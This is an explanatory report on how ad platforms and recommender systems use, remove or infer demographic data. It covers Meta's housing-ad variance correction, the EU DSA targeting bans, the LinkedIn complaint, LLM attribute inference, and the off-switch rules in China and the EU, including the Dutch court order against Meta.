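The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio for a group, such as women, is its share of all the advertisements of any kind that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the past 30 days. Heavy users therefore count for more, which is reasonable because they have more chances to see any given advertisement. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this advertisement's own impressions, meaning the times Meta displayed it. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

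$$\text{Variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\right|$$

Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% for Black users, 15% for Hispanic users, 55% for white users and 10% for everyone else. Impressions of the ad for the flat are split 12%, 15%, 63% and 10%, in the same order. The differences are 8, 0, 8 and 0 percentage points. The variance is 8%, because Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions from white users to Black users to make the shares match.

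Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their ZIP code area. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, says that Meta protects these estimates with differential privacy, which adds random noise. The company does not store a race for each user.

While the advertisement runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. If it multiplies the agent's bid for Ana by 2.5, the flat is worth 2.5 × 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, and it beats the shoes. The software that makes this adjustment receives the latest variance and a list of numbers summarising Ana as a user, but not her sex or race. Presumably it works because those numbers contain proxies for sex and race, the same feature of the data that caused the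 skew.

The two sides agreed on the proportion of advertisements that had to fall below a given variance. An outside firm, Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, checked the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
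|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated the results, but it used totals supplied by Meta and ran no advertisements of its own.

### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues ran tests in which they placed each advertisement twice for 24 hours on a $20 budget, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta might reject an unlabelled housing advertisement, so they advertised other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. The audiences came from lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

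In all 18 pairs of advertisements, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 pairs, it fell below 5%. The variance by sex needed less correction, because 15 of 18 advertisements were already under 5% without the system. The method probably overstates the system's effect, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them by averaging the corrected advertisements. But the raw shares also changed a lot. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair advertisement's audience without the system and 43–44% with it.

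Imana and colleagues found that switching the system on also cut the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. A likely reason, as in Ana's case, is that the agent has to bid more to reach someone the platform expects to ignore the advertisement, so the same budget reaches fewer people. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Lawyers call this levelling down, an odd result for a policy meant to widen access to housing.

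Some of this loss seems avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and generally reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did. However, an advertiser who does this is openly targeting by race and sex, which the 2019 settlement was meant to end. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using the estimates it already makes.

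The settlement also left gaps. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal, because the formula counts impressions rather than people. The system also ignores disability and national origin, and cannot detect a skew that affects only Black women, for example. Every advertisement counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt its largest campaigns, leaving out 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race, though they did not show that Meta does this.

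Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit advertisements in October 2023. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the result with no correction. The test was small and covered only one advertisement, but it suggests that Meta corrected less where no court had set a target.

### After the court's supervision

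The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement does not oblige Meta to keep the system running after that date, and it is unclear whether Meta has done so. A month before that date, Meta's rules still included the limits on what advertisers can select.

Federal pressure had weakened by then. National Mortgage News' *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising* reported that HUD's April 2024 guidance on digital housing advertisements warned that delivery algorithms might exclude protected groups. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD withdrew the guidance, effective September 2025, as part of a drive to cut regulation. In January 2026 HUD also proposed scrapping its rules on disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. HUD argued that courts should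 decide such questions, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). Cases like the one against Meta depend heavily on disparate impact, because an auction can be skewed without anyone intending it. EPIC (2026) urged HUD to keep the rules.

American advertisers can still target people by age and sex outside housing, jobs and finance, and can do so more precisely than before. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) lists under October a feature that attaches an age and gender to an individual image or video within an advertisement.

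### Europe's bans

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, focuses on the type of data used to target people. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to end all advertising based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The DSA instead contains two narrower bans, which have applied to platforms generally since February 2024.

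Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, which includes ethnicity, religion, political opinion, health and sexual orientation. The GDPR already required explicit consent for this. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the DSA is stricter because users cannot consent to an exception. But age and sex are not special category data, so a platform may still target perfume advertisements at women in their thirties.

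Lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches. Suppose a user often visits a page of kosher recipes and the platform lets advertisers target people interested in "recipes". On a narrow reading this is legal, because no advertiser selected Jewish users. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a broader reading, under which the platform breaks the law by using those visits to profile the user. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted special category data broadly, holding that an order for medicine from an online shop counts as health data. If the broader reading is right, the ban also covers the platform's own delivery choices, and complying with it would be much harder than removing some of the targeting options offered to advertisers.

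The ban doesn't cover contextual advertising, so a company can advertise weight-loss pills beside an article about eating disorders. It might not cover facts that people state outright, since a platform that reads "gay" from a profile arguably hasn't evaluated anything, though the GDPR still applies. It doesn't cover data brokers that don't run a platform. EDRi thinks it also doesn't cover Google's ads on other companies' websites, but Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that advertising networks probably count as platforms.

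Article 28(2) protects minors more broadly by banning advertising based on profiling with any of their personal data, once the platform is reasonably certain that they are minors. Platforms do not have to collect extra data to find out, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may still get profiled advertisements. Stricter age checks would identify more children but would also require gathering more information about everybody.

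### LinkedIn's groups

The LinkedIn case tested Article 26(3) within months. Advertisers on LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, could target people by the names of the groups they had joined. EDRi, Bits of Freedom, Global Witness and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (a German civil rights group) created a harmless advertisement and aimed it at groups including "Breast Cancer Survivors", "Jewish Professional Networking Group", "Groen Links" (the name of a Dutch green party) and a group for gay, lesbian and transgender entrepreneurs.

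EDRi's *Privacy win* explains that they also switched on Audience Expansion, LinkedIn's version of lookalikes, which shows an advertisement to people with similar attributes. This strengthened the complaint. LinkedIn might have argued that reading the membership list of a group people chose to join is not profiling, but that is much harder to argue about people whom software picked because they resembled breast cancer survivors.

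The four organisations complained to the European Commission in February 2024. According to Bits of Freedom's *A privacy win! LinkedIn restricts ad targeting after our complaint*, the Commission sent LinkedIn a formal request for information a month later. Such a request is the first step towards a possible infringement case, which EDRi thought could lead to fines of hundreds of millions of euros. On 7 June LinkedIn announced that advertisers anywhere in the world could no longer use groups to target members in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), though they could still target members elsewhere this way.

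LinkedIn admitted no wrongdoing and said it wanted to "prevent any misconception" that advertisers could indirectly target Europeans by special category data. EDRi replied that large companies don't give up revenue to avoid a misconception, which is fair, although neither side has said how much revenue was involved. The case took four months, compared with almost four years from HUD's complaint to its settlement with Meta. LinkedIn only had to remove one option, whereas Meta had to change its auction. The Commission never ruled on whether LinkedIn's option was illegal, so the case does not settle how broadly the ban applies.

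LinkedIn's decision also stops advertisers who had good reasons for using the option. A cancer charity can no longer advertise a support service to the survivors' group, and a Jewish business association cannot use LinkedIn's groups to find members. They can still advertise to everyone, but they would spend most of their money reaching people who aren't interested.

### Why privacy and discrimination need different remedies

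The LinkedIn complaint was mainly about privacy. A breast cancer survivor may not want a company to use her illness to sell her things, even if the offer is good and nobody else misses out. By contrast, a woman who never sees an advertisement for a flat has lost a chance to rent it, though the platform may have revealed nothing about her.

Facebook has restricted ad targeting in roughly opposite ways for children and for housing. Before the DSA, it voluntarily limited the targeting of under-18s to age, gender and location, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Announces New Limits on Ad Targeting to Children*. It stopped using their interests and activity on other websites, the data that intrudes most on private life. For housing ads, it removed age and gender but kept an approved list of interests.

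Pershan and McCrosky argue that a platform can prevent discrimination with more data or with much less. With more data, it can record or estimate a trait and correct for it, as Meta did with race. But thieves or governments may then obtain the data, and the platform can only correct for traits it has thought to measure. With much less data, the platform can't sort people into groups, but what it shows people suits them less well. Deleting only the sensitive fields is the worst compromise for preventing discrimination, because the behavioural data can reproduce the unequal treatment while the company loses its means of measuring it. Deleting them still improves privacy, since there are fewer facts to leak.

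Prices can also differ by group. The dating app Tinder charged users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service and younger users $14.99 or less. In 2018, in *Candelore v. Tinder*, a California appeals court allowed a lawsuit over these prices to proceed, rejecting the company's argument that younger people generally have less to spend. A limit on data collection would hardly have helped, because a dating app needs to know its users' ages. A 2025 New York law instead requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Shoppers who see the notice can go elsewhere, but it doesn't tell them whether, for example, men are charged less than women.

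## What a recommender loses when demographic data is removed

Lawsuits forced Facebook to stop using age, sex and ZIP code when it picked audiences for housing advertisements. Netflix also leaves age and sex out of its recommendations, though no court or regulator required it to. Removing demographic data makes recommendations worse only to the extent that the data helped predict what people want. In most tests, it helps somewhat with new users and barely at all with users whose habits the system has already recorded.

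### New users and established users

Cortes (2018) measured both cases on a million ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, in *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization*. He extended matrix factorisation by also fitting each user's taste vector to their age band, sex, occupation and US region. A score of 1 in the table would mean that the software put each user's favourite films in the top five places, in the right order.

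| Method | Established users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.6060 | 0.5185 |
| Highest average rating first | 0.7862 | 0.7584 |
| Matrix factorisation, ratings only | 0.8166 | – |
| Matrix factorisation with demographic data (best version) | 0.8180 | 0.7658 |

Using established users' own ratings raises the score of their recommendations by 0.0304 over a list that is the same for everyone. Demographic data adds another 0.0014, less than a twentieth as much. Descriptions of the films, such as tags for mood and theme, add about three times as much as demographic data.

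For new users, demographic data adds 0.0074 to the score, roughly a quarter of what a person's own ratings add. This gain depends on the model. Another model that Cortes fitted to the same demographic data scored 0.7414, worse than showing everyone the same list.

This test probably understates the value of demographic data, because it only covers how people rank films they had already chosen to watch. *A Generic Coordinate Descent Framework for Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2016) describes a harder task, predicting which of 68,000 videos each of 200,000 YouTube users would watch. For first-time users, a model that used their age, sex, country and device did about twice as well as a list of the most popular videos. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these four facts, but country may account for much of the improvement, since people mostly want videos in a language they understand.

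The value of demographic data fades for a simple statistical reason. In the model in *A Scalable Recommendation Engine for New Users and Items* (2022), the estimate of a person's taste is a weighted average of what their demographics suggest and what their own feedback suggests, and the more precise source gets more weight. Suppose the demographic guess is as informative as four ratings. After *n* ratings, its weight is

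$$w = \frac{4}{4+n}$$

This is 100% for someone who has rated nothing, 50% after four ratings and 9% after forty.

The loss can also be larger for a minority than the average suggests. In *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, Schedl and Bauer (2019) tailored a music recommender to separate age groups on the site Last.fm. Recommendations improved for every group up to age 18 and got worse for adults, probably because adults supply most of the data, so a shared model already suits them and children's tastes have little influence on it.

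Location also matters more for newcomers than for regulars. Most people who reach Airbnb through an advertisement are logged out, and many have never used it. *Proximity Features* (Jiang, Thangamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the approximate location of a visitor's internet address to place them in a group of about 1,000 neighbours. Airbnb then draws on what the group has searched for and booked, and on its mix of birth decades. An unidentified visitor in Seoul now sees Jeju Island and Osaka, whereas the old system showed everyone the same popular destinations. In live tests on the pages people reach from advertisements and search engines, this raised the number of first-time bookers by 2.0% and all bookings by only 0.011%. Much of the gain presumably comes from the neighbours' behaviour, so the tests don't show how much location alone contributes.

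Companies can also ask new users what they like. Netflix invites new members to pick a few titles. The streaming platform in *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) asks for favourite artists and languages. Only some people finish the sign-up questions, so the platform relies on demographic data and other fixed facts for the rest. Demographic data is therefore most useful for people who don't answer the questions.

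### Why Netflix dropped age and sex

Netflix's best-known statement on demographic data came from Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, in a 2016 interview with Wired. *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016) quotes him as saying of all three, "We put that in the garbage heap." In a longer version of the quotation in The Mary Sue, he calls 99% of the company's data garbage and 1% gold. Netflix still says that its recommendations do not take demographic information such as age or gender into account.

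Yellin's explanation was about prediction. Netflix grouped people by taste, so a member in New Orleans could be in the same group as one in New Delhi. Morris adds that people within any demographic group usually differ from one another more than the groups differ on average. His example, that 90% of Netflix's anime viewing happened outside Japan, is weaker evidence than it appears. Japan probably had fewer than a tenth of Netflix's members, and if so, Japanese members watched more anime than average.

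Poor prediction is a likelier main reason than privacy for Netflix's decision to give up demographic data, and it fits Cortes's results for established users. Netflix did have a privacy motive after the dispute over its second contest, but that dispute was about publishing data, and a company that had given up data to protect its customers would normally want the credit. Netflix also lost little by the decision, because its members start producing viewing data on their first evening.

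Other companies do use demographic data. Brown (2026) writes in *Recommended Selves* that social media recommenders typically consider age, gender, location and language to find similar users, although behavioural history matters most.

### How habits reveal the missing fact

A company that deletes a demographic fact can still infer it from other data. Suppose a company has no record of Ana's sex and starts from even odds. Ana buys a magazine that 40% of women and 10% of men buy. Women are four times as likely to buy it, so the odds that she is a woman rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second, independent habit that is also four times as common among women raises the odds to 16:1, or 94%.

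Habits that reveal little individually can reveal a person's gender when combined. Starting from even odds, ten independent habits that are each only 1.2 times as common among women would give odds of 6.2:1, or an 86% chance, that the person is a woman. The absence of a habit is also evidence. If Ana had not bought the magazine, the odds that she is a woman would have been 60:90, or a 40% chance.

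Real inferences are usually weaker than this, because habits overlap. Someone who buys a brand's shampoo probably buys its conditioner, so the second purchase adds little information. The starting odds also matter. Only 28% of MovieLens users are women, so the same two habits would raise the probability that a user is a woman to 61% and then 86%.

*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) tested how much information about users' sex a film recommender picks up from viewing histories alone. A classifier given only the recommender's vector for each user identified their sex with 69.8% balanced accuracy, a measure that weights men and women equally and gives 50% for guessing.

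Even the finished recommendations contain clues to a user's demographics. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports using recommendation lists alone to infer sex correctly for 76% of MovieLens users, age group (out of seven) for 47%, and occupation (out of 21) for 21%. Always guessing "male" would be right for about 72% of users, so the result for sex is only a small improvement.

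### Facebook's audience tool without age, sex or ZIP code

The best real-world test of removing demographic data followed Facebook's 2019 housing settlement. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced its lookalike tool with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, ZIP code, relationship status, religious and political views, school, and the sex a user was interested in. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both tools the same deliberately skewed lists of people and compared the results.

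To test for sex, the researchers drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They had each tool build an audience from each list, then showed that audience a bland advertisement for Google Search. With the all-female list, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. With the all-male list, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%. The results for age were similar. From a list of 18- to 24-year-olds, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

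Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report who sees an advertisement by race. The researchers combined North Carolina's voter records, which include race, with Facebook's estimates of how many people an advertiser can reach each day. In the paper's worked example, an audience modelled on white voters had a daily reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 when the researchers excluded a separate list of 900,000 white voters. The audience therefore included 37,000 of the 81,000 people Facebook could reach from that list, or 46%. Repeating this with a list of Black voters shows whether the audience leans white or Black. The researchers used the same method for political party.

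| People on the starting list | Overlap measured with | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black list / white list | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Black list / white list | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democratic list / Republican list | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Democratic list / Republican list | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

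With the old tool, an audience built from Black voters included 3.8 times as large a share of the Black list as of the white list. With the new tool, it was 5.1 times as large. This run overstates the new tool's skew. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the race test with 20 fresh lists for each group, they found slightly less skew with the new tool than with the old one. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so the racial make-up of the whole audience is unknown.

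Real customer lists are rarely all male or all white, but the researchers also tested a realistic case. They took the role of an employer looking for people like its current staff, and used Facebook's own employees as the starting list. The new tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% men, compared with 54% when the starting list was random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience based on Facebook employees and 15% of the one based on random Americans.

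Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement. A tool that selects people who behave like young men will select young men. They apply this lesson to a 2019 proposal by the US housing department to protect companies from some discrimination claims if their models' inputs contained no close substitutes for protected traits. The example of the ten weak habits shows why such a test would fail, since none of those habits is a close substitute for sex on its own.

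### Removing the information itself

A company can instead try to remove every trace of a trait from its model. The usual method is adversarial training. The recommender compresses Ana's viewing history into a vector and uses it to predict what else she will watch. A second model, the adversary, sees only the vector and tries to guess her sex. The two train together. The adversary tries to reduce its own error, while the recommender tries to reduce

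$$L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

*L*<sub>rec</sub> is the recommender's error and *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the adversary's. The minus sign rewards the recommender when the adversary fails, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for this. After training, the researchers freeze the recommender and train a new attacker from scratch, in case the recommender is protected only against the adversary it trained with.

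Escobedo and colleagues cut the attacker's accuracy on films from 69.8% to 59.1%, while the recommender's ranking score fell from 62.7 to 61.2 out of 100. On music, the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% and the ranking score from 47.5 to 46.5. Ranking quality therefore dropped by 2.0–2.5%, while the attacker lost about half of its advantage over guessing on films and four-fifths of it on music. Removing sex and age together reduced ranking quality on films by about the same amount.

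This loss is small, but it looks much larger than the loss from deleting the field. In Cortes's test, leaving demographic data out lowered the score for established users by less than 0.2%, although the two papers measure ranking differently. The extra loss makes sense if women and men on average like somewhat different films, because some of what the vector records about Ana's taste is then also information about her sex, and training cannot remove that information without damaging the record of her taste.

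Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, doubt some earlier papers' claims to have removed a demographic trait perfectly. Some of those papers tested on people whose data the recommender had already seen in training, so it could learn to hide each person's trait individually. In others, the attacker trying to infer the trait may have memorised its training examples and so failed on anyone new. Vassøy and colleagues' own best model still leaked a little when tested on new users. Given one random woman and one random man, an attacker could tell which was which about 60% of the time, and age leaked to a similar degree.

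They also found that by this point the recommendations revealed almost nothing about users' sex or age. Removing more of this information from the vectors would therefore reduce quality without helping to treat groups alike. It could still improve privacy, because an employee or thief who obtained the vectors could infer users' sex or age more accurately than by guessing.

Other versions of the method give users more control. Some let each person choose which traits to hide. Another adds and deletes films in a person's viewing history until the adversary can't predict the trait. It can then show the person what it changed and how their recommendations differ.

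### What language models infer from ordinary text

Language models can find proxies in words as well as habits. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post whose writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school to watch the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. The post doesn't mention a city or age, but these details suggest that the writer is in Doha and is about 28 to 33.

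*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of such inferences, and it found that anonymising the text did not stop them. Browser extensions that warn people before they send personal details to a chatbot have the same weakness. They catch the name of a city but tend to miss a landmark that gives the city away (*Beyond PII*, 2025).

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to profile people. On artificial posts, all three inferred eight attributes, including income, occupation and birthplace, with 87–89% success. The scoring was generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. On the real Reddit histories of 208 people, after the researchers filtered out direct statements of age and sex, the best method was right about 92% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably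 do better.

A typical inference about a personal attribute relied on about 3% of a person's posts. Given only those posts, GPT-4o recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. People could therefore make their age considerably harder to infer by rewriting a few posts, if a tool identified which ones.

People can also reveal their demographics without writing anything. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. In 2022, Meta removed advertisers' options for targeting sensitive interests. The model got users' sex right 75% of the time and put 41% in the correct one of seven age brackets, compared with about 15% for random guesses that followed the national age distribution. It rarely picked the correct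 one of 12 income brackets, but its guesses were off by 2.7 brackets on average, compared with 4.1 for random guesses that followed the national income distribution. It also named the right political party for 40%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the volunteers were clearly not typical Australians. The most common party in the national data was right for only 3% of them.

In a sample of 100 browsing sessions, six human judges identified the user's sex correctly 74% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 76% of the time. For education, the humans were right 34% of the time and the best model 51%. A browser extension that blocks ads or finds coupons already has permission to read the page, so its maker could collect this information without Facebook or the user noticing.

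A chatbot may also infer things about its user that its answers don't reveal. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) put stereotyped content into conversations and then asked the models about the user. The models mentioned the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, showed that the content had changed how the models represented the user. For the Llama model, the probe never labelled the user Asian in neutral conversations, but did so in up to 24.6% of the stereotyped ones. Users therefore can't reliably find out what an assistant assumes about them by asking it.

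### Telling a model who the user is

Developers could tell a model a user's demographics instead of leaving it to infer them. Researchers have mostly studied this through sociodemographic prompting, in which the prompt names a group and asks the model to answer as a member of that group would. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) draws on 47 papers that use this method and finds that they differ in how they ask the model to adopt the role and in which words they use to signal the group, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

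Attempts to simulate people's subjective judgments from their demographic group have had discouraging results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which is about whom the technique helps and whom it hurts, cites a 2025 paper by Sun, Pei and colleagues whose title calls it "not yet an effective approach". The recommender case suggests why. If people within a group differ more from each other than the groups do, a model given only a person's group can at best produce the group's average opinion, and at worst a caricature of it.

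Simulating a group is a different task from helping one person, though. The closest evidence on helping comes from an experiment on general conversation by Kirk and colleagues, in which people liked a model less when its prompt described them than when it had been trained on human ratings. Demographic facts should help more when they change the correct answer. A safe dose of a medicine can depend on age, for example, and a tenant's rights depend on where she lives. Age is only a weak hint about taste in films, and a few words about what the person enjoyed last month would be more useful for recommending one.

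### Measuring discrimination without the data

Privacy rules encourage companies to hold less demographic data, but nobody can compare how well a product works for women and men without knowing each user's sex. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reports that, on public music and film data, the quality of recommendations depended most on how much a person used the service and how popular their tastes were. Among demographic factors, age mattered most, followed by country and sex. People who get poor recommendations may use the service less, so it collects less data about them and its recommendations get even worse. A company with no record of its users' ages would not notice this happening to older people.

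Outsiders can get demographic data from other sources, as Sapiezynski and colleagues did with voter records, and use it to check a company without its help. But of the two states in that study, only North Carolina publishes voters' race, and people who register to vote have not agreed to take part in tests of Facebook.

A company can also estimate the trait, as Meta does with race to correct its housing advertisements. Users don't have to disclose anything, but the estimates are wrong for many of them, and privacy groups object to this kind of inference.

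Using data from volunteers avoids the problem of consent. The advertisements that Chen and colleagues studied came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project in which about 2,000 people installed a browser plug-in and answered questions about themselves. However, volunteers may not be typical of users, and the study shows that data people donate for an audit can expose them.

The most promising reply is that an audit needs demographic data about very few people. Suppose a service with 100 million users asks a sample of them for their sex, gets answers from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and checks what share of each group finds something worth watching. If the true share is around 50%, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The service would need to record the sex of only one user in 50,000, and could keep the answers away from the recommender. Removing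 a trait doesn't require everyone's data either. Escobedo and colleagues used the sex and age of 6,040 people for films and 8,663 for music.

Sampling works less well for small groups. If one user in 200 is deaf, a random sample of 2,000 will include about ten deaf people, far too few to show whether the service fails them. The auditor would have to seek out deaf users and ask about their disability, and EU law treats that information as special category data.

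## Laws that require a way to turn personalisation off

China and the EU require companies to let each user turn personalisation off. This takes much more data out of the ranking than deleting age or sex, which changes everyone's list slightly, but it only affects people who find the switch and use it. The company also has to build another way of ordering items that doesn't depend on guessing what the user likes.

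### What fills the feed instead

When Ana turns personalisation off, the film service can still show her what is popular with everyone else. This also works for short videos and shop goods. In 2023, TikTok announced that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world.

A social network can instead show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, as Facebook and Instagram do. The list of those accounts is personal data, but sorting their posts by date isn't profiling, because it doesn't involve predicting anything about the user. The platform could also show the newest posts from everyone, but on a service as large as Instagram nearly all of them would come from strangers.

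A feed of followed accounts can run out of posts. If each account posts once every four days, someone who follows 200 accounts gets 50 posts a day, but someone who follows eight gets only two. Sorting by date also favours accounts that post often. A shop that posts every hour takes up 24 places a day, so a close friend's one post of the week is easy to miss. A feed of popular items never runs out, but it serves people with unusual tastes badly.

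Turning personalisation off changes how the company orders items, but the company can still record what the user watches. It therefore does little for someone who fears that a data breach or court order will expose that record. It does more for someone who dislikes seeing a platform's guesses about them, or who worries that the platform uses those guesses to hold their attention.

### China's off switch

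China's rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by its internet regulator and three other government departments, took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. A shopping app that offers the first option can still rank goods by total sales. If a user turns recommendation off, the company must stop it immediately.

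The largest apps complied quickly. TechNode reported that month that the video app Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister), the search engine Baidu, the shopping app Taobao and the messaging app WeChat all had a switch to turn personalisation off. Some apps, including WeChat, also began listing the personal information they collect and where they share it.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* translates an article by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who tried turning off personalisation on Taobao and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. It took him a fair amount of time to find the switches, even though he was looking for them. With personalisation off, Zhihu's "Select" page showed at most three new items a day. It kept repeating answers from many days earlier and sometimes showed the same item twice on the first page.

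Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the alternative dull on purpose. This was one man's rough count in the first days of a new rule, and Zhihu may have put little work into a feature that few people would use. But Zhihu already had a "Hot List" of its most visited questions, and none of them appeared on his page. Article 17 requires a switch but sets no standard for the feed users get when they turn personalisation off, so a company can comply and still give them good reason to turn it back on. Large experiments at Alibaba and Douyin, covered in a later section, are better evidence of what people lose without personal data.

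Xiong suggested requiring companies to get express permission before they personalise anything. That would make personalisation opt-in, and the default has a large effect on which setting people end up with.

### What the EU requires

In the EU, Article 27(3) of the DSA covers online platforms that offer more than one way of sorting items. They must let users choose and change their preferred option at any time, directly and easily, from the part of the screen where the platform sorts the items. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out that Article 27(3) does not require platforms to offer a choice.

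Article 38 requires very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders. Instagram orders its home page, comments and short videos (Reels) separately, so each needs its own option. Users have no right to any other kind of feed, such as one designed to show a wider range of political views.

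Article 25 bans what designers call dark patterns, interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The three articles don't specify how prominent the option to turn personalisation off must be or how long the platform must remember a user's choice. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3), and a Dutch court was the first to answer both questions.

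### The Dutch case against Meta

Bits of Freedom, one of the groups behind the LinkedIn complaint, objected to how Facebook and Instagram handled their non-profiled feeds. In April 2025 it and other European groups complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, according to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*. With a Dutch election due on 29 October, Bits of Freedom then went to the Amsterdam District Court. It used summary proceedings, in which a judge can issue a provisional order within weeks.

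The summons from Bits of Freedom (2025) describes how users could switch from Meta's profiled feed to one in date order, an option Meta had offered since March 2022. On Instagram's Android app, users reached it by tapping the Instagram logo, but nothing on the screen indicated this. On Facebook it was in a separate menu. Whenever a user closed and reopened either app, the profiled feed came back. Users also had to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day and always wanted date order would have had to choose it 3,650 times a year.

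On 2 October the judge largely agreed with Bits of Freedom. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* sets out the findings for each screen:

| Screen | Route to the non-profiled version | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch from "For You" to "Following" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the logo | No |
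| Instagram Reels | Behind a label, or after a swipe | No |
| Instagram comments | Switch from "For You" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook home | Through two levels of menu | No |
| Facebook comments | Switch from "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | None, only a search page | No |

The automatic reset also broke the law. The judge reasoned that users choose the other feed deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't show they have changed their minds. Having to choose repeatedly wears people down, which the judge called "choice fatigue" and treated as a dark pattern.

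The court gave Meta two weeks to fix the failing screens and make the choice last until the user changed it. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge refused some of the group's other requests, such as a "Profiled" label on the screen. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) advises platforms of any size to expect that users' choices must persist, and to put the control on the screen it affects.

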